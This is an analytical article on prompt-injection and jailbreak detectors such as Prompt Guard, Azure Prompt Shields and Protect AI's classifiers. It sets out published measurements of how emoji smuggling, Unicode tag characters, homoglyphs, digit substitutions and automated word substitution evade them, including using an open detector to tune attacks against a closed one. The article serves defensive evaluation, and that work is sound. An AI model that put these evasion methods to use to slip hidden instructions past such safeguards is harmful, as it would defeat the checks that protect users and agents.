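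Meta presented the second version in April 2025 as part of LlamaFirewall, a free set of security tools for AI agents (language models that use software to carry out tasks). *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the detector as a fast first filter. A second tool, AlignmentCheck, uses a much larger language model to check whether an agent's actions still serve the user's request.

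The change that most directly addresses the 2024 failure is the tokenizer's added resistance to inserted whitespace and fragmented tokens, though Meta publishes little about how it works. In general, a tokenizer can resist added spaces by producing the same tokens for "p i a n o" as for "piano". The classifier then receives a word it was trained on and needs no extra training on spaced-out text. The tokenizer comes with the model, so developers who download the detector get this defence automatically, unlike a defence in separate code. It would not by itself reverse look-alike letter or digit substitutions, which change the characters rather than the spacing.

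Meta also changed the training objective, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. Classifiers normally train on cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the correct label a low probability. Meta added a penalty based on "energy", a measure taken from a 2020 paper on recognising unfamiliar inputs. Before a classifier gives probabilities it produces a raw score for each label. With raw scores s₁ for benign and s₂ for malicious, the usual definition is

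energy = −log(e^s₁ + e^s₂)

Raw scores of 2 for benign and 0 for malicious give an energy of about −2.1 and an 88% probability that the text is benign. Scores of 8 and 0 give about −8.0 and a probability above 99.9%. Training with cross-entropy alone keeps pushing benign prompts towards the second case. Meta's penalty applies to benign prompts with strongly negative energy. It discourages the model from becoming extremely confident about the harmless texts it was trained on, and was meant to reduce false positives on unfamiliar ones. Meta says that prompts similar to known attacks now reliably receive the highest scores. This may not hold for an attack whose tokens no longer resemble a known one.

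The third change narrowed the task to explicit override attempts and dropped the injection label. Chennabasappa and colleagues explain that the first version raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted or what the application was for. Meta uses AlignmentCheck to detect subtler attacks.

Meta also expanded the training data with synthetic injections and material from its own attempts to break earlier versions. It does not say whether the new data included spaced-out prompts. Chennabasappa and colleagues list instructions hidden in a PDF as zero-width text among the risks that Prompt Guard covers, but they give no detection rate for such text.

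### Recall at a 1% false positive rate

Meta's main evidence of improvement is higher recall, or detection rate. Meta set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of benign prompts, then measured the share of attacks the detector caught. The first version caught 21.2%, and the larger of the two new models caught 97.5%.

| Detector | Recall at 1% false positives, English | AUC, English | AUC, multilingual | Time to check 512 tokens |
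|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 21.2% | 0.987 | 0.983 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 97.5% | 0.998 | 0.995 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 88.7% | 0.995 | 0.942 | 19.3 ms |

AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt. Chennabasappa and colleagues report an AUC of 0.98 for the larger new model in English, while the model card gives 0.998. The lower figure is probably a misprint, since it would make the new version's AUC lower than the old one's.

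The first version had an AUC of 0.987 but a recall of only 21.2% because an attack counted as detected only if it outscored 99% of the benign prompts. The AUC implies that the missed attacks outscored about 98.5% of benign prompts on average, so many must have fallen just short of the threshold. A slightly lower threshold would probably have caught far more attacks but raised more false alarms. Much of the second version's rise to 97.5% recall may therefore come from lower scores for a small group of benign prompts that used to look like attacks. Meta attributes the increase to the new training objective, which is consistent with this explanation.

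Meta built the benchmark privately from datasets it had not used in training. Chennabasappa and colleagues say the benchmark measures only how well a detector catches jailbreak techniques, which fits the second version's narrower task better than the first version's broader one. Meta does not explain how it combined the first version's three labels into one score. If it counted the injection label as a detection, harmless commands that triggered this label would have raised the threshold and lowered recall.

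Meta also does not describe any of the benchmark's prompts as altered, so the rise from 21.2% to 97.5% does not show whether the new tokenizer works.

Meta also compared the detectors on AgentDojo, a public test in which planted text is meant to make an agent do something its user did not ask for. Meta set each detector's threshold so that false alarms reduced the agent's performance on ordinary tasks by 3%. The larger new model prevented 81.2% of attacks and the smaller one 78.4%, compared with 67.6% for the first version and 22.2% for Protect AI's detector. Chennabasappa and colleagues also report a separate comparison, with a smaller loss of performance, in which the larger model cut successful attacks from 17.6% of runs to 7.5%.

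These results measure real harm more closely than an evasion rate does, because they count attacks that the agent carried out. But Chennabasappa and colleagues used recorded runs in which every attack was of one type, and they acknowledge that the detector may not be enough against more varied attacks. The recordings also do not capture how an attacker would respond to being blocked, for instance by altering the text and trying again.

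### Why the original 450 prompts are a poor re-test

The 450 SORRY-Bench prompts may be a poor test of the tokenizer repair in Prompt Guard 2. Most appear to be direct questions about harmful subjects, not attempts to override instructions, so the new version could correctly label them benign under its own definition even in ordinary spelling. A benign label on the spaced version would then not show whether the tokenizer had failed.

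Third-party scores on unaltered text suggest how much the definition of an attack matters. The software organisation mozilla.ai publishes results for Prompt Guard 2 in its undated documentation page *Prompt Guard*, without specifying the model size. Recall was 97.3% on a set named "gandalf", probably a collection of players' attempts to override a chatbot's instructions in a game of that name. On another set, from the company deepset, the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks), was only 0.235. If the detector raised no false alarms on that set, its recall was about 13%. The most likely reason for the gap is that the deepset collection labels as injections many prompts that do not explicitly override any instructions.

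A fair re-test would take override attempts that Prompt Guard 2 flags in ordinary spelling, put spaces between the letters, and count how many it still flags. It would also need harmless text spaced the same way, because a detector that flagged all text with spaced letters would score perfectly on the attacks.

### Later tests on altered text

The closest thing to a measured re-test is *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), from Kookmin University in Seoul. It tested the larger Prompt Guard 2 model on 405 prompt injections that contained digits in place of letters, look-alike letters or zero-width characters. At the standard threshold of 0.5, the model flagged 131 of them (32.35%) and passed the other 274 as benign, an evasion rate of about 68%.

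Alteration accounts for only a small part of that rate. The detector flagged just 36.9% of all 2,070 injections in the test set, most of which used ordinary spelling. Excluding the 405 altered prompts raises the figure to about 38%, roughly six percentage points above the rate for the altered prompts. That gap cannot be attributed to alteration, because Shire and Kim did not test the same prompts with and without it. The altered prompts may have contained fewer explicit override attempts.

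The low overall rate is probably due mainly to Meta's narrower definition. Only 29% of the injections in the collection are direct overrides. Others build a false context, try to extract protected information or plant instructions in a tool's output, and Prompt Guard 2 may let many of these through by design. The thresholds also differ. Meta tuned its own to a 1% false positive rate on its benchmark, whereas Shire and Kim measured a 15% false positive rate at the standard setting, on harmless prompts they had selected because they resembled attacks.

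Shire and Kim also trained three detectors, which flagged between 96% and 99% of the 405 altered prompts. One was a fine-tuned DeBERTa model from the same family as Meta's. A small classifier can evidently learn to recognise altered text if its training data includes some, which fits the explanation that the 2024 failure came from a shortage of examples. The result is weak evidence that the detectors would catch new kinds of alteration, because their training data contained the same three kinds as the test. None of the 405 prompts had spaces between all its letters, so the study did not test the original weakness.

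Two other outside tests give individual examples, not evasion rates. *Tokenization Confusion* (Chester, 2025), a June post from the security firm SpecterOps, showed that a larger language model could still interpret some altered prompts that Prompt Guard 2 had labelled benign. *When the Firewall Fails* (Claremont Graduate University, 2025), a student's account of tests by the Turkish online retailer Trendyol, describes several altered prompts that passed LlamaFirewall. It also reports that LlamaFirewall blocked only about half of 100 attack prompts, but it gives no result for the same prompts in ordinary spelling and includes no reply from Meta.

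Cisco said Meta had fixed the spacing problem in the first version. None of these later tests retried the spacing change, and Cisco may well be right about it. But Chester's and Trendyol's examples show that other ways of disguising an attack still work against the redesigned version, and Meta warns on the model card that attackers may develop methods specifically to bypass the detector.

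## Six detectors under twelve character alterations, 2025

Hackett and colleagues ran the same attacks in ordinary and altered spelling to measure how twelve character alterations affected six detectors. Their paper first appeared in April 2025, the same month as Meta's redesigned detector, so the Meta product they tested is the first Prompt Guard. The final version, *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025), came out in August under a new title, in the proceedings of a workshop on language-model security in Vienna. It repeats the claim of up to 100% evasion. The rates given here are from the April version.

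### Prompts, labels and the definition of evasion

The prompt injections came from safe-guard-prompt-injection, a public collection of 10,296 attacks and harmless prompts. The researchers took the 650 attacks from its test set of 2,060 examples and removed those that were really jailbreaks, which left 476. The 78 jailbreaks came from an open repository. Software applied each of the twelve alterations to every prompt, so a detector had to classify 936 altered jailbreaks or 5,712 altered injections.

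Four of the detectors were tested against both prompt injections and jailbreaks: Azure Prompt Shields, Meta's Prompt Guard, Vijil's detector and the first version of Protect AI's. NVIDIA's NeMo Guard was tested only against jailbreaks. The second version of Protect AI's detector, which is not meant for jailbreaks, was tested only against injections. The average for each type of attack therefore covers a different set of five detectors.

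The researchers used each detector's highest-ranked label and did not tune any thresholds. For Meta's detector, they counted either attack label as a detection, which was generous to Meta. A developer who applied only the jailbreak filter to users' text, as Meta advised, would have let through at least as many altered jailbreaks as the test recorded.

This test counts an evasion whenever the detector labels an altered attack benign. A jailbreak with accents added therefore counts even if the detector also missed it in ordinary spelling. Mindgard's 2024 test of Azure, by contrast, counted only verdicts that changed.

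The researchers discarded the 1,410 harmless prompts in the test portion, so they have no false positive rates. The test set has only 78 jailbreaks, so each one changes a detection rate by 1.3 percentage points. A rate near 50% for one detector and one alteration has a margin of error of about 11 points either way on the jailbreaks and about 4.5 points on the 476 injections.

Both collections are also public, so vendors may have trained their detectors on some of the same prompts. The detectors would then catch more of the unaltered prompts than they would of new attacks, which would make the drop after alteration look larger.

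### Average evasion for each detector

Hackett and colleagues report each detector's average over the twelve alterations. Each jailbreak average converts exactly to a whole number of prompts out of 936, which confirms that every alteration has equal weight. The last column gives these numbers, which are calculated from the averages and do not appear in the paper.

| Detector | Average evasion, prompt injections | Average evasion, jailbreaks | Altered jailbreaks missed, out of 936 |
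|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 87.95% | 91.67% | 858 |
| Protect AI, first version | 77.32% | 51.39% | 481 |
| Azure Prompt Shields | 71.98% | 60.15% | 563 |
| Meta Prompt Guard, first version | 70.44% | 73.08% | 684 |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guard | Not tested | 72.54% | 679 |
| Protect AI, second version | 20.26% | Not tested | – |

Five of the six detectors missed more than half of the altered attacks they were tested on. Azure's hosted service did no better than the free downloadable detectors as a group. Testers could see the downloadable detectors' scores but only Azure's verdicts, which made no difference here because the software altered every prompt the same way, without using any detector's response.

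Among the four detectors tested on both attack types, injections evaded detection more often than jailbreaks, at an average of 76.9% against 69.1%. The order reverses in the averages for all five detectors in each test, at 65.6% for injections and 69.8% for jailbreaks. This is because the second version of Protect AI's detector, tested only on injections, lowers the injection average by more than 11 points.

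Emoji smuggling and Unicode tags account for most of that detector's 20.26% average. If it missed every injection hidden in either way, those two alterations contribute 16.7 points, and it missed only about 4% of the injections altered in the other ten ways. It was clearly the best detector against visible changes to letters in prompt injections. But it missed 68% of injections under word substitution, so Mindgard's *Outsmarting AI Guardrails with Invisible Characters and Adversarial Prompts*, the firm's summary of the paper for a general audience, is right to conclude that no detector was best overall.

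An average over twelve alterations is also more useful for comparing detectors than for estimating what a determined attacker would achieve. Someone who wanted only to get past the detector would use the most effective alteration, and for each of these six products at least one alteration worked every time.

### Evasion for each alteration

The paper gives exact averages for six alterations and one shared range for five more. It does not discuss the results for spaces between letters separately.

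| Alteration | Average evasion, prompt injections | Average evasion, jailbreaks | Altered jailbreaks missed, out of 390 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji smuggling | 100% | 100% | 390 |
| Upside-down text | 63.54% | 100% | 390 |
| Reversed text | 78.69% | 99.23% | 387 |
| Digits for letters | 81.18% | 94.62% | 369 |
| Unicode tag characters | 90.15% | 81.79% | 319 |
| Accents, homoglyphs, zero-width characters, underlining, wide letters | 44–76% | 44–76% | – |
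| Deleted characters | 26.82% | 7.95% | 31 |

The two tables give exact figures for only six of the twelve alterations, but each detector's average covers all twelve, so subtracting the known results gives an estimate for the rest. The other six, simple visible changes such as spaces, evaded the detectors an average of about 58% of the time for injections and 59% for jailbreaks.

Average evasion stays high without the two methods that hide text, emoji smuggling and Unicode tags. It falls from 65.6% to about 60% for injections and from 69.8% to about 66% for jailbreaks.

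Deleting characters at random had by far the least effect. Unlike the other alterations, it adds nothing unfamiliar. "Piano" might become "pino", but many other words stay whole, and a long jailbreak contains enough of the usual phrases for the classifier to recognise. The length of jailbreaks may also be why deletion worked less well on them than on injections. The five detectors together missed 31 jailbreaks with deleted characters, but Azure alone had missed eight of the originals, so deletion may have added very few misses.

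Upside-down text, which replaces each letter with a character that looks like the letter rotated, shows the largest difference between the two kinds of attack. Every jailbreak written this way evaded all five detectors, while injections evaded detection 63.54% of the time on average. The inclusion of Protect AI's second version in the injection test explains only part of the gap. Even if that detector had caught every upside-down injection, the other four would have missed an average of only 79%. For reversed text and digits, by the same calculation, the other four could have missed 98% or more, so the choice of detectors could explain almost all of the difference. The paper doesn't explain why these classifiers flagged some upside-down injections but no upside-down jailbreaks.

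The researchers attribute the results to tokenizers and training data. That explanation fits upside-down and reversed text well, since both leave a classifier with almost no familiar tokens. It is more surprising that the detectors flagged fewer than 6% of the jailbreaks altered by replacing letters with digits, because people have written "p1ano" for decades and vendors could easily have generated training examples.

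### Prompts that the detectors had already missed

The published evasion rates include attacks that the detectors missed even without alteration. Azure Prompt Shields flagged 70 of the 78 jailbreaks in ordinary spelling (89.7%) and missed eight, so an alteration with no effect would have had an evasion rate of 10.3%. The published 60.15% is about 50 percentage points higher than that. This correction and those that follow are calculated from the paper's published tables.

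Azure detected 70 of the original jailbreaks, which produced 840 altered versions, and missed eight, which produced 96. If it missed all 96, the remaining 467 of its 563 misses were altered versions of jailbreaks it had originally detected, or 55.6% of the 840.

That figure is a minimum, because an alteration can also make the detector catch a jailbreak it had missed, as zero-width characters did in the 2024 test. For each such catch, one more of the 563 misses must have come from the jailbreaks that Azure caught before they were altered. Emoji smuggling and upside-down text evaded Azure every time, so at least 16 of the 96 must have stayed undetected, which puts the maximum at 65.1%. Between 56% and 65% of the attempts to disguise a detectable jailbreak therefore succeeded. The published average is a fair estimate of that rate, although it overstates the net change.

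The correction is less reliable for injections because the published rates appear to come from sets of different sizes. The detection rates for unaltered injections fit a set of 650, the number of attacks before the researchers removed the jailbreaks, whereas the attack rates fit the 476 that remained. For example, one of the rates for word substitution against Azure is 63.03%, which is 300 out of 476. No whole number out of 650 gives that percentage, since 409 gives 62.92% and 410 gives 63.08%.

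The unaltered rates therefore probably include 174 jailbreaks that played no part in the attacks, more than a quarter of the larger set of 650. If a detector flagged 60% of that set, it could have flagged anywhere from 45% of the injections, if it caught every jailbreak, to 82%, if it caught none. Neither extreme is likely, but the difference between the two published injection rates is only a rough measure of what the alterations added.

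### Why emoji smuggling evaded every detector

A 100% evasion rate across six products from five vendors suggests a shared failure before classification begins. Mindgard attributes it to the tokenizers, which discard the invisible characters attached to an emoji. Any text hidden in those characters is lost, and the classifier receives only the emoji. "Benign" is the correct label for that input, and a classifier that flagged it would also flag an ordinary message containing the same emoji.

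In that case, the method would get any text past the detector, regardless of its wording. Training on more examples of smuggled attacks would not help either, as long as the tokenizer removes the part that distinguishes them. The 100% result reflects a gap in how the detectors read text, and it would be the same however good the classifier was.

Mindgard's explanation may not apply to every product. Vijil built its detector on ModernBERT, whose tokenizer can represent any character as a series of bytes and so probably keeps some trace of the hidden text. If so, the classifier received a long run of strange tokens that it had never learned to connect with words or attacks. The outcome is the same, but training could in principle fix this failure.

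The five detectors tested on jailbreaks flagged 71 of the 390 hidden in Unicode tags. One detector could have caught all 71, which would be 91% of the jailbreaks it was given, or several could have caught a few each. In either case, at least one classifier must have received something from the tag characters and treated it as suspicious. Determining whether it responded to the attack or only to the presence of tags would require testing harmless text hidden in the same way.

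### From evasion to success against the protected model

The protected model may also be unable to interpret the characters that a detector's tokenizer discards. If so, an emoji that evades the detector would be only an emoji to the model, and the attack would fail even though the evasion rate was 100%.

Hackett and colleagues acknowledge that this question needs more rigorous measurement, and they do not report how often GPT-4o-mini, the model behind their detectors, followed the altered prompts. Mindgard is less careful in its summary, which describes zero-width characters, Unicode tags and homoglyphs as "remaining readable to LLMs" without supporting figures.

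Other tests suggest that models vary greatly in how often they follow hidden instructions. Trend Micro, a security firm, measured this for seven models on Amazon's cloud service with a ready-made test from garak, NVIDIA's free tool for probing language models. The test sends instructions in invisible Unicode tag characters.

| Model | Success rate of hidden instructions | Equivalent out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
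| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.50% | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 56.25% | 18 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 31.25% | 10 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 15.62% | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 12.50% | 4 |
| Mistral Large (24.02) | 6.25% | 2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 3.12% | 1 |

All seven rates are multiples of one in 32, so Trend Micro probably made 32 attempts per model, or a multiple of 32. With so few attempts, the order of the lower four could easily change in a second run, but the difference between 28 and 1 is too large to be chance. At least one widely used model decoded tag characters without help and usually obeyed them. Trend Micro had a reason to choose a test that made the attack look dangerous, because it was advertising a product that blocks such prompts, though the low rates for most of the models weakened its sales pitch. It reports that the product reduced every rate to zero.

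The test records only whether the instruction worked, so a low rate may mean that a model failed to decode the text or that it declined to act on it. According to Garak's documentation, models also differ in whether they decode text hidden in tags or variation selectors (the characters used in emoji smuggling). All seven models Trend Micro tested date from 2024 or earlier. Their successors may follow hidden instructions more often because they can decode more, or less often because developers have trained them to ignore such text or begun to strip it out.

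These results allow a rough estimate of how much the protected model matters. The detectors in the 2025 experiment missed 90.15% of injections hidden in tags. Multiplying that by the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives an overall success rate of about 79%, compared with less than 3% for Mixtral. The two tests used different prompts, so neither figure is a prediction, but the risk from a given evasion rate evidently depends heavily on the protected model.

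There is even less evidence on emoji smuggling, the alteration with the highest evasion rate, because Trend Micro's rates cover only tags. A model that does not decode the hidden text unaided would need visible instructions, which would give the detector ordinary words to classify. The 100% evasion rate in the 2025 experiment applies to prompts without such instructions.

Models can read visible alterations more easily, so the uncertainty is more often about whether they comply. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models* (2025) tested character-level attacks on the models themselves. Several models with 7 to 14 billion parameters were vulnerable to more than 80% of the attacks, while a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's GPT-OSS series was vulnerable to 18.5% on average. Size did not consistently predict vulnerability, and the study gives more weight to architecture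 and training. Trend Micro's results also show no consistent effect of size. Claude 3 Opus, the largest model of its generation, obeyed hidden instructions less often than the mid-sized Claude 3 Sonnet.

The study also found that models that write out their reasoning sometimes began to comply with an altered request there but then gave a harmless answer. These models had understood at least part of the altered text, but their safety training stopped the attack at the last step. Similarly, ChatGPT and Claude understood the spaced-out request in Robust Intelligence's 2024 test and refused it. A detector failure does less harm when the protected model is as resistant as GPT-OSS. With one of the weaker models, the detector may be the only obstacle, and the evasion rates in the 2025 experiment are then close to the attack's success rates.

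### Azure in 2024 and 2025

Azure Prompt Shields is the only product Mindgard's researchers tested in both years. Mindgard said in October 2024 that Microsoft had deployed stronger mitigations, and the two sets of results might seem to show whether they worked.

SecurityInfoWatch reported one overall figure for the 2024 test, a drop in jailbreak detection from 89% to 7% after character alterations. The 7% is probably an average over the four alterations that worked. It cannot include zero-width characters, because Azure appears to have caught every jailbreak containing them, which would have raised an average over five alterations to at least 20%. Under the 2025 definition, 7% detection is a 93% evasion rate, or about 74% if zero-width characters are included. The average evasion rate in 2025 was 60%.

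Most or all of that fall in the average could come from the choice of alterations rather than a change in the detector. The 2025 experiment kept the five alterations from 2024 and added seven, including deleted characters, which hardly worked on any detector, and emoji smuggling, which worked on all of them.

Replacing letters with digits allows a more direct comparison, because the 2025 total was low enough to limit how many jailbreaks any one detector could have caught. The five detectors together flagged only 21 of the 390 jailbreaks with digits. Even if Azure's detector made all 21 detections, it missed 57 of its 78 jailbreaks, or 73%. In 2024, digits were among the four alterations that reduced its detection rate to about 19% or less, so at least about 81% evaded it. The detector may have improved slightly between the two tests or not at all, but it remained easy to evade with digits.

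No such limit is available for accents, homoglyphs, spaces and zero-width characters. Azure's average evasion rate for the six alterations without exact averages, which include these four, lies between 30% and 57%, after subtracting the most and the least it could have missed under the other six. That range allows for evasion of 81% or more for accents, homoglyphs and spaces, and none for zero-width characters, if the two new alterations, underlining and wide letters, were fairly ineffective. It also allows for a substantial improvement in Azure's detection.

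A before-and-after comparison also requires dates for the Azure tests, but Hackett and colleagues date only their disclosures to vendors, which ran from February 2024 to April 2025. Mindgard's separate notices suggest that the Azure results might be older than the rest. Mindgard reported the weakness in Prompt Shields to Microsoft on 6 June 2024. It did not report the one in Meta's detector until 11 March 2025 (*Meta Prompt Guard Guardrail Evasion*, 2025), and it reported the one in Protect AI's detectors a day later (*Protect AI Jailbreak and Prompt Injection Guardrail Evasion*, 2025).

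The protected model suggests a later date. The 2024 test used GPT-3.5 Turbo, whereas the 2025 paper used GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024, a month after the report to Microsoft. If the researchers ran all of the Azure tests with GPT-4o-mini, they ran them in July 2024 or later, but they could still have finished before October. They could also have combined earlier verdicts with the newer model, because a detector's verdict does not depend on the model behind it.

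The experiment tested Microsoft's mitigations only if the runs took place after October 2024. In that case, the mitigations did little against the digit substitution and nothing against emoji smuggling. Mindgard's summary slightly favours the view that work remained to be done in 2025. It says that vendors "are already working on fixes" and names Microsoft and NVIDIA as having acknowledged the issues, but it does not say which alterations the fixes would cover.

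Mindgard has published the experiment's prompts in their original and altered forms, each with the name of the alteration, so anyone with an Azure account could measure how many of these attacks the service misses now.

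## Word substitutions and help from an open detector

Hackett and colleagues also attacked the six detectors by changing words instead of characters, using the same prompts and definition of evasion. On average across the detectors, these attacks succeeded 48.7% of the time for injections and 30.2% for jailbreaks, compared with 65.6% and 69.8% for the character alterations. However, the weakness to word changes is harder to fix, because it lies in what a classifier has learned about language rather than in how its software reads characters.

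### Ranking words, then replacing them

In a word substitution attack, a program ranks the words of a prompt by how much they influence the detector's verdict, then replaces the most influential ones while trying to keep the prompt's meaning.

Suppose a classifier sorts messages into "music" and "other", with a threshold of 0.5. It gives "The piano recital starts at noon" a music score of 0.96. Removing "piano" lowers the score to 0.70, while removing "noon" lowers it only to 0.95, so "piano" has much more influence. Replacing "piano" with "keyboard" might lower the score to 0.81. The label would still be "music", but the lower score would show that the change helped.

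Someone who sees only the label, as with Azure Prompt Shields, gets "music" for all four versions of the sentence and cannot tell which change helped.

The eight methods date from 2018 to 2020, before anyone sold prompt-injection detectors. Alzantot, BAE, BERT-Attack, PWWS and TextFooler change whole words. DeepWordBug and Pruthi introduce misspellings, and TextBugger does both.

### Average evasion for each detector

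The table gives each detector's average over the eight methods. The numbers of prompts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Detector | Average evasion, prompt injections | Injections missed per method, out of 476 | Average evasion, jailbreaks | Jailbreaks missed per method, out of 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, first version | 95.18% | 453 | 24.36% | 19 |
| Protect AI, second version | 67.87% | 323 | Not tested | – |
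| Azure Prompt Shields | 62.91% | 299 | 12.98% | 10 |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 14.76% | 70 | 35.58% | 28 |
| Meta Prompt Guard, first version | 2.76% | 13 | 12.66% | 10 |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guard | Not tested | – | 65.22% | 51 |

For injections, the detectors rank very differently under word substitutions than under character alterations. Vijil's detector did worst against altered characters, missing 88% of injections, but missed only 15% when words were substituted. The second version of Protect AI's detector did best against altered characters but second worst against substituted words. A buyer who compared these products on only one kind of alteration could easily choose one that is weak against the other.

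Meta's 2.76% is the lowest average in either half of the experiment, but it is weaker evidence of resistance than it looks. The first Prompt Guard applied its injection label very broadly, even to plain questions, and the researchers counted that label as a detection. A command with one word replaced by a synonym is still a command, so the detector would probably flag it too. The test included no harmless prompts, so it can't show how much of the result comes from recognising attacks and how much from flagging nearly everything.

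Protect AI's first version missed 95.18% of the same injections. Hackett and colleagues don't explain why its result differed from Meta's. The most likely reason is that Protect AI's classifier relied on a fairly small number of telltale words, so replacing a few of them was enough to evade it.

NVIDIA's detector missed almost two thirds of the jailbreaks, which is surprising because it classifies an embedding, and replacing a word with a close synonym should change the embedding little. Its decision trees apply fixed cut-offs, so small shifts in the embedding may have been enough to change the classification. Alternatively, the replacements may have changed the meaning more than intended. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

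Hackett and colleagues consider TextFooler the most effective method overall, with average evasion rates of 46.27% on injections and 48.46% on jailbreaks. BERT-Attack did better on injections (57.57%) but much worse on jailbreaks (23.85%).

TextFooler's results on jailbreaks fit the idea that visible scores help. It got only nine of the 78 jailbreaks past Azure, but an average of 45 past the other four detectors, all of which returned scores. Meta's detector is a counterexample, because it also returned scores and the eight methods together did no better against it than against Azure. Scores make the search easier, but it can still fail if the classifier's verdict doesn't depend on a small set of words.

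### Why long jailbreaks can resist small changes

Hackett and colleagues attribute the weaker results on jailbreaks to the length and complexity of the prompts. In a short prompt, replacing a single word can remove most of the evidence a detector relies on. Many jailbreaks repeat the same idea in several ways, so a detector may still recognise them after some words are replaced.

Longer prompts also make the search larger. A prompt with ten replaceable words and five alternatives for each has 6¹⁰ possible versions, or about 60 million. With a hundred such words, it has more than 10⁷⁷. A program can't try that many, so it has to change a few words at a time, and a few words matter less in a long prompt.

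This explanation fits only two of the four detectors tested on both kinds of attack. Azure and the first version of Protect AI's detector missed a much smaller share of jailbreaks than of injections, but Vijil's and Meta's missed a larger share. All four received the same prompts, so length cannot be the only cause. What each vendor trained its classifier to recognise probably matters at least as much.

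### Protect AI's rankings against Azure

An attacker who cannot see Azure's scores can download another company's detector and study that instead. Hackett and colleagues tested this by using the second version of Protect AI's detector to rank the words in each prompt, replacing words according to that ranking, and sending the results to Azure. The method can work if both classifiers learned to rely on some of the same words, which is plausible for products trained to recognise the same well-known attacks.

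The paper reports the gains as relative changes. Converted into prompts, they look quite different.

| Method | Jailbreaks missed by Azure, out of 78 | With Protect AI's ranking | Injections missed by Azure, out of 476 | With Protect AI's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot | 10 | 10 | 295 | 343 |
| BAE | 9 | 10 | 300 | 338 |
| BERT-Attack | 9 | 11 | 311 | 348 |
| DeepWordBug | 12 | 14 | 303 | 321 |
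| Pruthi | 11 | 9 | 296 | 293 |
| PWWS | 12 | 15 | 292 | 341 |
| TextBugger | 9 | 12 | 333 | 337 |
| TextFooler | 9 | 10 | 300 | 343 |

TextBugger had the largest relative gain in the experiment, 33.33% on jailbreaks, which was a rise from nine missed prompts to 12. Even if three more jailbreaks were missed and no previously missed one was caught, three changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four. The paper's text once gives TextBugger's starting rate as 15.38%, which would mean no gain, but its table gives 11.54%, and only the table's figure fits Azure's published average of 12.98%.

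That average is about 10 jailbreaks out of 78, and Azure had missed eight of the 78 before any words were changed. If those eight count as evasions under every method, as the paper's definition implies, word substitution alone added one to four. With the borrowed rankings, the average rose from about 10 to about 11. Six of the eight methods improved, but the jailbreak results are also compatible with the rankings having no effect.

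Protect AI's detector is also not meant to detect jailbreaks, so its scores may be a poor guide to which words make Azure flag them.

The injection results are much stronger evidence. Seven of the eight methods improved. Five gained between 37 and 49 prompts, too many to attribute to chance, while DeepWordBug gained 18 and TextBugger four. Pruthi lost three. The average evasion rate against Azure rose from about 64% to 70%. (The starting figures in the table average 63.8%, slightly more than the 62.91% the paper reports for Azure elsewhere, but the difference is too small to affect the result.)

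Much of the 64% may have nothing to do with word substitution. Without the borrowed rankings, seven of the eight methods each got 292 to 311 prompts past Azure. Such different methods would be unlikely to get such similar results unless most of those injections already evaded Azure in their original wording. In that case, hiding its scores did protect Azure fairly well against the unaided search, and the open detector removed part of that protection.

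The experiment therefore supports the claim that one vendor's downloadable detector can help an attacker evade another vendor's closed one, at least for injections and this pair of products. The attacker still has to send altered prompts to Azure to learn which ones pass. Hackett and colleagues assumed that Azure would accept unlimited queries, and a limit would slow the attack.

### Whether a reworded attack still works

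Substituting words can change a prompt's meaning, whereas altering characters keeps the original words in an unusual form. A high evasion rate for word substitutions could therefore partly reflect prompts that are no longer attacks.

In the papers that introduced these methods, people checked the results, but mostly for an easier task. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which presented TextFooler, people's labels for original and altered film reviews matched 92% of the time, and their labels for the logical relation between paired sentences matched 85% of the time. In *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), human judges labelled 85% of altered film reviews correctly.

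A review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognisably positive, but an instruction has to keep its details. If "rename the piano file" becomes "retitle the keyboard folder", the sentence is still a request about computer files, but the model would rename the wrong thing.

Later studies questioned whether these substitutions preserve meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) argued that researchers should ask people directly, and gave examples of film reviews whose meaning TextFooler had changed. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), people rated 100 word pairs from each of four methods: TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE. BERT-Attack and BAE use a language model to propose words that suit the surrounding sentence, but the paper notes that a word can suit its context perfectly and still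 mean something else. PWWS takes synonyms from a dictionary-like database and often chose one for the wrong sense of the word.

Stricter checks on meaning may make many of these attacks fail. To test whether any valid attacks would remain, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, had people attempt the task by hand. The participants found many substitutions that made a classifier mislabel the text but kept its meaning. Their texts read no more naturally than those of the best programs, but the participants needed far fewer attempts. So the classifiers do have a weakness, even if automated methods overstate how easily attackers can use it.

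*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) measured how much force reworded prompts kept, which Hackett and colleagues did not do for their substituted prompts. Biswas tested 91 prompt injections against Prompt Guard 2 and the second version of Protect AI's detector. A language model reworded each injection to read like ordinary document text, and the detector's score helped choose the version used. This method changes more than single words, but it exploits the same reliance on wording. The miss rate rose from 59% to 99% for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model and from 65% to 87% for Protect AI's second version. Biswas set both thresholds far below the usual 0.5, which makes a detector flag more, so the usual threshold would have caught no more of the injections.

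The rewording made the attacks much less effective. The original injections succeeded in 38.5% of attempts against a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B. The versions chosen to evade Prompt Guard 2 succeeded in 15.4%, and those chosen to evade Protect AI's detector in 19.8%.

| Out of 91 injections | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Protect AI, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in original wording | 54 | 59 |
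| Missed after rewording | 90 | 79 |
| Worked on the model in original wording, with no detector | 35 | 35 |
| Missed after rewording and worked on the model | 14 | 15 |

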